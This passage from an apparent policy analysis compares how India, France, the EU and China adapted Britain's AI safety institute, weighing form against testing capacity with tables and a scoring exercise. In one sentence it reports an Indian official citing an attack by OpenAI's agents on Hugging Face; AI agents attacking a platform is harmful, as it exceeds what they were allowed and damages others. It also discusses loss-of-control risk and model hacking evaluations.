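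That November, a committee appointed by the ministry proposed a wider role for the institute in the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025). The institute would test AI systems, draft standards, explain how existing laws apply to AI, and represent India abroad, while regulators would remain responsible for enforcement. The committee listed loss of control over AI among the risks, but it also stressed deepfakes of women and harm to children, and wanted a classification of risks suited to Indian society.

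Official descriptions differ on whether the institute has been established. The committee called it "recently established". In February 2026 PIB's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), a summary from the government's press office, listed it among the institutions that the guidelines recommended establishing. A month later the government magazine New India Samachar (2026) described it as already at work. In October Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026) reported that Sudeep Shrivastava, the IndiaAI Mission's chief operating officer, expected more projects after the institute's "formal constitution". Shrivastava counted 13 projects, five more than the ministry had listed in December 2024. The research is probably going ahead under the institute's name while the institute has no settled form.

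India's focus on local uses has also come under pressure. In September 2026, Rediff's *India Prioritises People-Centric AI Amidst Global Pause Calls* (2026) cited ministry sources who contrasted India's "people-centric" applications with the frontier models that worried other countries. Within weeks, Shrivastava cited Claude Mythos and an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face as reasons for proper regulation. The IT minister promised a consultation paper by early November, but it was still not out in December. The ministry attributed the delay to developments in advanced models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). India may now need frontier-model testers, which its design made a low priority.

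### France

France began with a joint AI Evaluation Center, which two state laboratories started in 2024. Inria researches computer science, and LNE specialises in measurement and testing. CFG listed the center's tasks as developing new evaluations, providing the infrastructure for them, and running a regular evaluation campaign. This role was narrower than the British institute's and close to what LNE already did for other products.

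On 31 January 2025, ten days before the Paris summit, the French government announced INESIA, the national institute for the evaluation and security of AI. INESIA is not a separate legal entity. It links Inria and LNE with ANSSI, the cybersecurity agency, and PEReN, a government office that gives regulators technical help with digital platforms. The prime minister's secretariat for defence and security and a directorate of the economy ministry steer it jointly.

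The French government presented INESIA as a way to bring together expertise that France already had. Its founding tasks were to analyse risks to national security, evaluate the performance and reliability of models, and support the regulation of AI. Britain's institute also tests models and studies security risks, but INESIA's regulatory role reflects France's obligation to apply the EU's AI law. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, noted that neither France nor India, when announcing its institute, discussed the possibility that advanced AI would be hard to control. That possibility was one of Britain's original reasons for testing models.

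The French bodies could cooperate without INESIA. In a review of a cyberattack exercise linked to the Paris summit, ANSSI (2025) described a risk analysis that it had led and 19 countries had signed. Inria, LNE and PEReN contributed, as did the data protection regulator and the defence ministry's AI agency, neither of which was a founding member of INESIA.

France was an established tester by 2026. It had taken part in two of the Network's joint exercises, and Germany's new institute had begun exchanges with it.

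### The European Union

The EU's AI Office has a different origin. It grew out of the AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release. In June 2023, when Britain still had only a taskforce, the European Parliament added an AI office to its version of the law. The Commission formally created the office in January 2024, within its department for digital policy.

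The EU's AI Act gives the European AI Office most of its tasks. The office draws up codes of practice with companies, tests general-purpose models that may pose "systemic risk", and enforces the rules for such models. If a company's documents are not enough to show whether it complies, the Commission can demand access to the model and evaluate it, whereas the British institute has to negotiate for access. The Act as adopted in 2024 also allowed the Commission to fine the makers of these models from August 2026.

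CFG argued in 2024 that the office "is not an AI Safety Institute". The office was the only body in the comparison with regulatory powers, it had the broadest remit, and it had to balance safety against promoting innovation. CFG thought that enforcing the law might make it harder for the office to win companies' trust, and suggested leaving risk assessment to a new research organisation, perhaps modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory.

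The EU AI Office went months without a head of AI safety, and lack of money does not explain the delay. It began with €46.5 million from existing budgets, while the American institute had $10 million for a year. Within 81 days, by contrast, Britain's taskforce had hired researchers with more than 50 years' combined experience at leading AI laboratories.

CFG's judgement covered only those first months. The office now does much of an institute's work, including joint hacking tests and contracts for biological tests, although the doubt about trust remains.

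### China

China's AI Safety and Development Association grew out of a campaign by well-connected experts. Singer and colleagues, who conducted dozens of interviews, named several, including the computer scientist and Turing Award winner Andrew Yao; Xue Lan, an adviser to China's State Council; and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs. Some had warned about catastrophic risks from AI for years. When Britain and the United States announced their institutes, these experts saw an opening for more formal cooperation and wanted a Chinese counterpart.

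Several groups seemed to want to be China's AI safety institute. During 2024, institutions appeared in Beijing and Shanghai, along with websites that claimed to represent a Chinese AI safety institute. The association meant that the government did not have to choose among them. It brought together Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and research groups under the industry ministry, among others, and its members remained independent. The association made its public debut in February 2025 at an event alongside the Paris summit.

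The China AI Safety and Development Association's main job was to represent China in international discussions, and it was also meant to advise the government. It did not test models itself, though some members did. In June 2025, Singer and colleagues found no sign that it had its own staff, research teams or budget. Its telephone number and address were at Tsinghua, and its website was only in English. Its name also seemed to suit each audience, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese.

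The Chinese government had less reason to create a new testing body. Since 2023, Chinese law had required companies that offer generative AI to assess their systems for security, mainly to prevent politically sensitive output. A central body like Britain's might have had to compete with the regulators and laboratories already involved in this work.

At the launch, the founders distributed a document that welcomed other countries' safety institutes and called for them to cooperate, with the United Nations as the main forum. It also proposed early warning thresholds for AI that might threaten human existence. This proposal was closer to Britain's original concerns than anything in the French or Indian announcements. Singer and colleagues believed the experts were genuinely worried, but the government backed them mostly because it wanted to take part in global discussions.

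In July 2026 China was not a member of the Network, and it is unclear whether the association has acquired staff or begun testing. American trade restrictions on the Beijing Academy may make cooperation harder, although Singapore had worked with the academy on red-teaming. Business Standard reported that the American and Chinese presidents agreed in September to set up a channel for communicating about AI safety and incidents, so the two governments may need the association less as a go-between. Without testing of its own or a clear place in government, the association does not count among the eleven adopters.

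### Features kept, dropped and added

The table compares each body with the British institute of 2023. "Kept" means the two share a feature, even if the government did not copy it from Britain.

| Body | Kept | Dropped | Added | Degree of transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India: IndiaAI Safety Institute | Name, advisory role, research, testing as a stated task | A central team of testers, priority for frontier models | Cells in partner organisations, tools for local harms, guidance on Indian law | Adapting the idea |
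| France: INESIA | Testing, work on national security, lack of legal powers | English name, new organisation, stress on loss of control | Measurement expertise, support for regulation | Adapting the idea |
| EU: AI Office | Testing of the most capable models, work with foreign institutes | Voluntary access, separation of testing from enforcement | Codes of practice, compulsory access, fines | None at its founding; combination since 2024 |
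| China: AI Safety and Development Association | Concern with catastrophic risks, foreign partnerships | Its own testing, clear government status | A coalition of experts, emphasis on development and the United Nations | Inspiration |

None of the four is a copy of the British model. France most clearly adapted the idea, because its government accepted that the state should test AI models but left the testing to existing laboratories. The mandate of India's institute also adapts the idea. The institute's projects alone would suggest that the British model only inspired it, since the ministry had chosen eight of them before it announced the institute.

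The law that founded the EU's AI Office did not draw on the British institute, but the office later combined its own legal powers with the institutes' joint exercises and testing software. China's association is a case of inspiration, because its founders took the foreign institutes as a reason to act but left out testing, the British institute's main work.

### Thinking about function, or fitting a label

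Reuse of existing organisations is weak evidence of whether a government was concerned with an institute's function or its label. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 per cent of governments concerned with function would build on existing organisations, compared with 90 per cent of those concerned with the label. Reuse would then raise the odds that a government was concerned with the label by a factor of only 1.5. New testing is better evidence. If 70 per cent of the first group but only 20 per cent of the second would be testing models within a year, such tests would raise the odds of a concern with function by a factor of 3.5. If the two pieces of evidence are independent and both motives started out equally likely, a government that did both was probably concerned with function, with odds of about 2.3 to 1.

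France did both. It also dropped the name that foreign audiences would recognise and kept the testing, the opposite of what one would expect from a government seeking only prestige. However, this is mainly evidence about the 2024 evaluation centre. INESIA was created just before a summit that France was hosting, and it brought together bodies that could already work with each other, so the prestige of the label explains INESIA itself better than it explains its member bodies. Joint tests that no member could have run alone would be evidence that INESIA had added more than a name.

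India's government consulted industry, academics and civil society before settling on a structure, and it gave its institute tasks that a British tester would probably neglect. This suggests real thought about function. But the government also kept the exact name, gave the institute a research programme already under way, and had still not formally constituted it 20 months after the announcement.

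In October 2026 Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, complained that India had not produced a single AI safety benchmark, although developing them was part of the institute's mandate. Vatsa's university runs one of the original eight projects. The same month, *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026), an opinion article in the Hindustan Times, urged the country to set up an institute, even though the government had announced one in January 2025.

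Slow progress does not prove that the government wanted only the label, because ministries can delay projects they want and a network of universities takes time to organise. The agreements with the partner institutions would be better evidence. If they funded new work, such as tests of frontier models in Indian languages, they would strongly support the view that the government wanted the institute for its function, but that view would be left without support if they mostly renamed existing grants.

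The founders of China's association seem to have planned it carefully to give China a recognised representative in discussions among institutes. A former vice foreign minister and a Turing Award winner may be more useful for that purpose than a laboratory, so the association was well designed for diplomacy. It would look like an institute in name only if its purpose was to test models, because it had a website for foreigners but no testers. The government could have both thought about what the association was for and wanted the international standing it would bring.

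Neither reading explains why the EU created its office, since legislators designed it to apply a law. The label reading fits the Commission's addition of the institute's duties in 2024, before the office had anyone to lead its safety work. The later joint tests fit the function reading better, though the office might have developed much the same skills anyway because of the Act.

### Whether the AI Office is a case of diffusion

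The EU would almost certainly have an AI Office even if Britain had never opened an institute. The European Parliament's June 2023 version of the AI Act is good evidence of this, because it included such an office four months before Sunak announced the British institute. The office would probably test models too, since the Act requires someone to judge whether the most capable ones are dangerous. Diffusion explains these features much less well than it explains why the office joined a network of institutes and compares its results with theirs.

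British influence on the EU AI Office's power to test models is harder to rule out. EU negotiators settled the rules for general-purpose models only in December 2023, a month after the Bletchley summit, and British and American plans to test such models could have encouraged them. Dated drafts from that autumn would help show whether this happened, especially if the power to evaluate models appeared or grew after the summit and the drafts mentioned the British or American institute. Without such evidence, the office's creation should not count as an adoption of the British model, though its duties as a safety institute should.

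Removing the office from the count would lower the rate of adoption only slightly, from nearly four governments a year to about 3.5, with nine following Britain in the 31 months to June 2026. It would have a larger effect on how similar the institutes appear, because the office is the only one of the eleven bodies known to have legal powers over AI companies, and without it they would all seem to lack such powers. The office therefore belongs in comparisons of what these bodies do, even though its founding is not evidence that governments copied Britain.

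## Whether the copies can do the work

A government can adapt the British design thoughtfully and still end up with an institute that cannot test a frontier model. Theories of why governments copy one another also predict how well the copies will perform, and most of these predictions are pessimistic.

### Failed transfer and decoupling

Dolowitz and Marsh named three ways in which a borrowed policy can fail:

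- **Uninformed transfer** happens when the borrower knows too little about how the original works. Japan may be an example, since its officials probably planned their institute before Britain had described its testing methods.
- **Incomplete transfer** leaves out something that made the original succeed. A government might copy the British institute's functions, for example, but not its freedom to pay testers more than other civil servants.
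- **Inappropriate transfer** overlooks differences between the two countries. A small country that lacked Britain's early start and its promises from companies might find that an institute without legal powers had nothing to test.

These failures need different remedies. Officials who know too little about the original can study it more closely, and they may be able to add a missing part with money or a change in the law. A design that does not suit the country has to change, however faithfully the government copied it.

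Decoupling, a lasting gap between an organisation's formal structure and its actual work, can develop even if nobody has misunderstood the original. Meyer and Rowan expected it mostly in organisations whose output is hard to judge. It is hard to tell, for example, whether a school has taught its graduates well, so a school survives partly by having what people expect of one, such as qualified teachers and a standard curriculum. Managers avoid close inspection because it might reveal that the work is going badly. They leave the work to professionals, keep the goals vague and count activities instead of results. In one of Meyer and Rowan's examples, hospitals count the patients they treat and try to ignore how many they cure.

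AI testing has the same problem. If an institute reports that a model cannot help anyone build a weapon, outsiders can rarely tell whether the testers missed something. A decoupled institute would therefore count the guides it published and the meetings it attended, and avoid measuring how often its tests failed to detect a known danger.

Meyer and Rowan did not regard decoupling as fraud. Employees who believe in an organisation often work hard behind the scenes to make it function. Appearances can also bring in resources. A university that hires a Nobel Prize winner gets less teaching for its money, but it may attract grants and better students. The well-known researchers who joined the first institutes were able to do the work, and their reputations may also have attracted resources.

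The Network's joint exercises are some evidence against decoupling, at least among the institutes that took part. Those institutes published the errors and computer faults that had distorted their results, which a decoupled organisation would probably have concealed. But this evidence is limited, because admitting a technical fault is much easier than admitting that an institute's findings make no difference to anyone.

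### Isomorphic mimicry

In *Looking Like a State*, Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews (2012) asked why many poor countries still had states unable to do basic jobs after governments and aid agencies had spent decades and billions of dollars on reform. Part of their answer was isomorphic mimicry, in which an organisation copies the outward form of a capable one without gaining its ability to do the work. Organisations have an incentive to do this when funders reward them for having the right laws and departments, whatever they achieve.

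Indian schools are one example. In 1996, researchers found that 48 per cent of teachers were absent in the rural areas they surveyed. In 2001 the government launched a national programme that paid for more teachers, better buildings and training, and enrolment rose. When researchers returned in 2008, their preliminary figure for absent teachers was again 48 per cent.

Only South Africa and Mauritius had better-rated public finance systems in Africa than Mozambique. But Mozambique's laws and formal procedures earned an average grade of B, while their use in practice earned a C. In the Solomon Islands, a foreign assistance mission built a modern courthouse that officials used twice in its first year, while a backlog of 800 cases kept growing.

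Pritchett and colleagues also estimated how long the weakest states would need to become highly capable. They put countries on a scale from 1, for Somalia, to 10, for Singapore. They then assumed that each country had started at 1 when it became independent and would continue to improve at its average rate since then:

Years to reach Singapore's level = (10 − s) ÷ [(s − 1) ÷ y]

Here s is the country's score and y is the number of years since independence. Myanmar scored 2.5 after 60 years, so it had gained 0.025 points a year and at that rate would need 300 more years to gain the remaining 7.5. On average across three measures of capability, the 15 weakest countries would need 672 years, and the group just above them would need 209.

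These are poor forecasts because countries can speed up and the measures often disagree. Haiti would need 583 years on one measure and 4,080 on another. Still, the figures show that many states had acquired very little capability after decades of reform.

Mimicry does more harm when a new organisation is given tasks before it can handle them, a second problem that Pritchett and colleagues call premature load bearing. An organisation that looks complete is likely to be given a full workload. When it fails, it loses political support, and its staff lose the chance to learn on easier work. Reformers often respond with more training or money, but neither helps much if the organisation still has too much to do.

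Several AI safety institutes could have this problem. The proposed role for India's institute ranges from testing to diplomacy, and the promised role for Australia's ranges from testing to helping with enforcement. Germany has been more cautious, leaving further topics to a second phase. This should help, as long as that phase does not begin before the institute has the staff for it.

### Weak states and rich ones

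Pritchett and colleagues draw their evidence mainly from countries very unlike most of those that have set up AI safety institutes. Singapore, their standard for a highly capable state, has one. Japan, Canada and Germany can run courts and schools, so a forecast of centuries of failure does not apply to them.

A school system depends on millions of good encounters between teachers and pupils every day, whereas an institute that tests AI models may need only a hundred or so specialists. Pritchett and colleagues accept that countries can simply import some technical solutions, such as vaccines. In this respect, Inspect, the free British testing software, is much more like a vaccine than a school system.

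One practice they criticise, "cocooning", may suit AI safety institutes. Reformers cocoon a project when they protect it from a weak bureaucracy by giving it a separate, well-funded unit. The critics object that the rest of the government seldom improves, but that may matter less here because a country needs only one AI safety institute. The British institute, which pays better than the rest of the civil service and was meant to run like a start-up, is a cocoon that seems to have worked.

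Rich countries are still vulnerable to mimicry. Meyer and Rowan wrote mainly about wealthy societies and took many examples from American schools and hospitals. They thought modern societies encouraged mimicry by offering more ready-made organisational forms to copy. Wealth does not make a safety test easier for a minister to judge, and a rich government can better afford an office that achieves little.

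How governments fund their institutes may therefore matter more than how rich the governments are. Pritchett and colleagues discuss "cash on delivery" aid, in which a donor pays for verified results and lets the recipient decide how to achieve them. Bitkom's proposal that Germany release money only as its institute hires leading experts partly follows this model. It would reward the institute for becoming able to test, but not for testing well.

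### What the institutes have

The table compares what is known about the eleven bodies' capacity. "NR" ("not researched") marks information that was not researched for this comparison, though the government concerned may well have published it.

| Body | Budget | Technical staff | Computing power | Access to unreleased models | Published evaluations | Route to a government decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
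| Britain | £66m a year (mid-2026) | More than 100 (mid-2026) | Priority access to national resources worth over £1.5bn (mid-2026) | Yes, by agreement | Many, including Claude Mythos (2026) | Advice to ministers and the prime minister (2026) |
| United States | $10m (2024–25) | NR | NR | Yes, by agreement (2024) | Several, including DeepSeek (2025); reportedly stopped by November 2026 | Commerce Department and, informally, the White House (2026) |
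| EU | €46.5m to set up (2024) | NR | NR | Legal power to demand access to models | Joint hacking tests (2025) | Its own legal powers |
| Japan | Unclear (2024) | NR | NR | NR | Joint tests (2025) | NR |
| Singapore | S$50m to set up the original centre (2022) | NR | NR | NR | Joint tests (2024–26) | NR |
| Canada | C$50m over five years (2024) | NR | NR | NR | Joint tests (2025) | Through its ministry |
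| South Korea | NR | NR | NR | NR | Joint tests (2025–26) | NR |
| France | Unclear (2024) | NR | NR | NR | Joint tests (2025) | Through the prime minister's defence secretariat and the economy ministry (2025) |
| India | NR | NR | NR | NR | No benchmark, according to one critic (October 2026) | Advice to regulators, as proposed (2025) |
| Australia | NR | NR | NR | NR | Joint tests by other Australian researchers (2025) | Support for regulators, as planned (2025) |
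| Germany | No long-term plan (October 2026) | Drawn from two agencies (2026) | NR | None to Claude Mythos at first (2026) | None known | Through its two host agencies (2026) |

Britain is the only country with an entry in every column, so the table cannot be used to rank the others, but it does show how far ahead the British institute is on the available measures. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported in October 2026 that the British government would invest another £120 million ($161 million) in the institute. At that exchange rate, UK AISI's reported yearly funding is about $89 million, nearly nine times what the American institute received for 2024–25. Canada's budget averages C$10 million a year. CFG also pointed out that Congress funds the American institute one year at a time, which makes long projects harder to plan.

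Most of the budgets date from 2024 or earlier, and some of those institutes may have received much more since. The totals also cover different work. Singapore's grant was for research on data sharing and other technologies, and the EU's AI Office has a law to enforce.

A small testing budget can make a model look safer than it is. According to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026), the British institute advised people reading the results of a hacking test to consider how much computing power the testers had used. If a model succeeds in one attempt out of ten, an institute that can afford only five attempts will see no successes about 59 per cent of the time. With 50 attempts, that figure falls to about 0.5 per cent.

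However, more computing power made little difference in the joint hacking tests of July 2025. The British warning concerned new models in 2026, which may make better use of the extra computing power. A poorly funded institute could at least report how much it spent and check whether the model was still improving when the money ran out.

Access to unreleased models is probably distributed even less equally than money, as the release of Claude Mythos suggested. Institutes without such access can still test open-weight models, which anyone can download. The British AI Security Institute found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as the leading closed models had been four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

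An institute without agreements can therefore study abilities close to those of the best models, if it has enough computing power to run a large one. It could not warn anyone before a closed model came out, but it could help banks and hospitals prepare for the attacks that such models make possible.

Test results also have to reach someone who can act on them. Britain's institute has unusually direct routes to senior politicians. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung would also be security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce. In November the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, whose office published the letter the next day.

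Those politicians may still be unable to stop a company. Rost rated the British institute "failing" on the power to correct or halt an AI system because it has no legal powers over companies. If a company refuses to provide a model before release, nobody has to tell Parliament. The ratings are one author's judgment, but the institute does lack these powers. A country could therefore copy it exactly and still have no way to act on a dangerous result.

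### The study of 24 countries

The broadest evidence comes from *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in November by the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. Its researchers assessed how prepared 24 countries were for the risks of frontier AI, using public information up to 31 August. The sample includes all ten countries in the table above and 14 others, among them China, Brazil and Ethiopia.

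The researchers divided preparedness into six areas and 22 indicators, and placed each country in one of five tiers on each indicator. They described the top two tiers as "relatively stable arrangements". Countries reached those tiers in 51 per cent of the 96 assessments for institutions and organisation, but in only 34 per cent of the 96 for technical safety and evaluation. Eleven countries had stable arrangements for safety research, but only five had them for controlling how AI systems are deployed.

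International work showed a similar gap. Fourteen countries had stable arrangements for taking part in international bodies, setting common standards and sharing test methods, but only seven had them for notifying other countries of risks and holding joint emergency exercises.

One would expect this if governments found it easier to create offices and attend meetings than to test models or handle an emergency. But the comparison does not cleanly separate form from function. The researchers counted joint testing as international participation, although it is technical work. To reach the top two tiers for safety research, a country needed a national research body or programme and a published report, plus dedicated funding or an official method of assessing risk. Meeting these criteria does not show that the research was good. Having an AI safety institute counted as a sign of institutional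 strength and was enough by itself to lift a country out of the lowest tier for coordination and regulation.

Relying on public evidence could have created part of the gap. The researchers recorded "No" when they found no evidence of an arrangement in their listed sources, though they acknowledged that it might exist. Governments usually publish their laws and announce new offices, but they have good reasons to keep tests of weapons or hacking secret. Two countries whose institutions are only as good as their testers could therefore appear to have much better institutions than testers.

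The results also cover whole countries, and companies' own test reports count towards a country's score, so a country with a strong AI industry could do well even if its government's testers did very little. The combined percentages also cannot show whether the institutes led to better technical arrangements in the ten countries that had them, because those countries are mostly rich, and the rich countries in the study were better prepared overall.

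Zeng Yi, one of the study's two leaders, and other members of the writing group are affiliated with the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Such an institute might benefit from a finding that countries need more technical work and more cooperation. The other leader was Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. The World Internet Conference published its criteria, so other researchers can check the judgements.

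The study supports the general idea that governments build institutions faster than technical ability, but it is weak evidence that any particular institute is an empty copy. It also covers only one date, so it cannot show whether the gap lasts, as decoupling requires. The World Internet Conference plans to publish a report every year, so later editions could show whether the technical scores catch up.

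### A form-and-function score

Researchers could look for mimicry more directly by scoring each institute's form and function separately. The following example uses two invented institutes. Each feature scores 0 if absent, 1 if partly present and 2 if fully present.

| Feature of form | A | B | Feature of function | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A name that foreign partners recognise | 2 | 0 | Staff who can design and run tests | 1 | 2 |
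| A published mandate | 2 | 1 | Enough computing power | 1 | 1 |
| A named director | 2 | 2 | Access to unreleased models | 0 | 2 |
| Membership of the Network | 2 | 0 | Published evaluations with full methods | 1 | 2 |
| A public launch | 2 | 1 | Findings that changed a decision | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **10** | **4** | **Total** | **3** | **8** |

Institute A's score for form is 7 points above its score for function, while Institute B's is 4 points below. A list of AI safety institutes would certainly include A and might leave out B, although B does far more of the work. B fits Pritchett and colleagues' argument that organisations can perform equally well with very different structures. They point to Dutch schools, which do at least as well as the average for rich countries under a different structure, in which the state largely funds pupils to attend a school of their choice.

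A total score can hide a serious weakness. If B lost its access to unreleased models, its function score would still be 6 out of 10, but it could no longer warn the government before a release. Researchers should look at the lowest score as well as the total.

Missing information is a bigger problem. Suppose A had published nothing about its computing power or its access to models. The other three features would give it 2 points for function, and the missing ones could add 0 to 4. Its true function score would therefore be between 2 and 6, and the gap between form and function would be between 4 and 8. Scoring the missing features as zero would give the largest possible gap. Because form is public almost by definition and function often is not, scores based on public information will tend to exaggerate mimicry.

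The scores also depend on the scorer's judgement. One person might give a small team of excellent testers 2 points, and another might give it 1. In a similar exercise, Rost handled this by publishing the evidence for every rating and marking the borderline ones, and called for independent raters to repeat the work. The same precautions would make sense for the institutes. The capacity table has enough information to attempt a full function score for only one of the eleven bodies, Britain's.

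### Growing into the form

Defenders of the newer institutes can reply that every organisation starts out weak. Even the British institute reportedly waited months for the access that companies had promised, but it went on to test many models before their release. A government may also reasonably set up an institute before it can do the work, since recognition can bring in staff and partners.

This reply is plausible, but a failing institute could say the same. Meyer and Rowan describe the promise of reform as one way organisations cope with a gap between their structure and their work. The promise makes the gap easier to accept, whether or not anyone intends to close it. So the reply is convincing only if the institute's ability is growing.

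*Escaping Capability Traps Through Problem Driven Iterative Adaptation (PDIA)*, a later paper by Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock, suggests what to look for. It recommends starting from a problem that local people have identified, letting staff experiment, learning quickly from the results, and involving many of the people a reform will affect. It contrasts this with importing a finished "best practice" and evaluating it long afterwards.

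An institute that followed this advice might begin by studying fraud against customers of local banks. Its testers would write a few tasks, try them on a model that anyone can download, and ask the banks whether the results were realistic. They would correct the tasks and try again. After a year, the institute would have its own test, staff who understood the test's faults, and banks with a reason to read the results. An institute that spent the year translating a foreign test and attending conferences might learn much less, even if it published as much.

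Institutes also have to grow fast enough to keep up with the models. The UK government reported in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that the length of some hacking tasks AI systems could complete on their own was doubling about every eight months. At that rate, the length grows eightfold in two years, so a test that was difficult when an institute opened may soon be too easy to be useful.

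If G is the gap between what an institute can do and what its job requires, g is how much its ability grows each year, and r is how much the job's requirements rise each year, then

Years to catch up = G ÷ (g − r)

Suppose Institute A needs 7 more points of function and gains 2 a year. It would catch up in three and a half years if its job stayed the same. If the requirements rose by 1 point a year, it would need seven years, and if they rose by 2 or more, it would never catch up. Young institutes therefore have to improve faster than their job becomes harder, a difficulty the Indian schools did not face.

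Some of the early copies now produce more than they did at first. Japan's institute had published no significant work on evaluations by October 2024, but it has since taken part in two joint exercises. The EU's AI Office, which went months without a head of safety, ran hacking tests in 2025 and hired specialists in biological dangers in 2026.

Singapore and South Korea are the best example of the kind of learning that Andrews and colleagues recommend. When they tested agents for data leaks a second time, they changed the method to fix a problem in their own earlier work, rather than repeating a test that Britain had designed.

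Most of these results come from joint exercises, so they do not show what each institute could do alone. A small team could contribute usefully to several exercises by borrowing software and dividing the work with its partners, yet still be unable to test a new frontier model by itself at short notice. The published results also contain little information about whether the institutes have gained staff, money or computing power since 2024.

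An institute's growth can also stall or reverse. India's institute was still awaiting its formal constitution in October 2026, and the American centre had reportedly stopped publishing reports by November. Neither case fits the idea that an institute will become able to do its work if given enough time.

Japan, Singapore, Canada and South Korea could show whether their institutes, the other early copies, are growing by publishing how many technical staff they employed at the end of 2024, 2025 and 2026 and which evaluations they ran without a partner each year. They could also list any decisions those evaluations changed. Rising numbers would support the view that these institutes had merely been young. If staff and independent tests had hardly increased while meetings and joint statements continued, decoupling would be a much better explanation.
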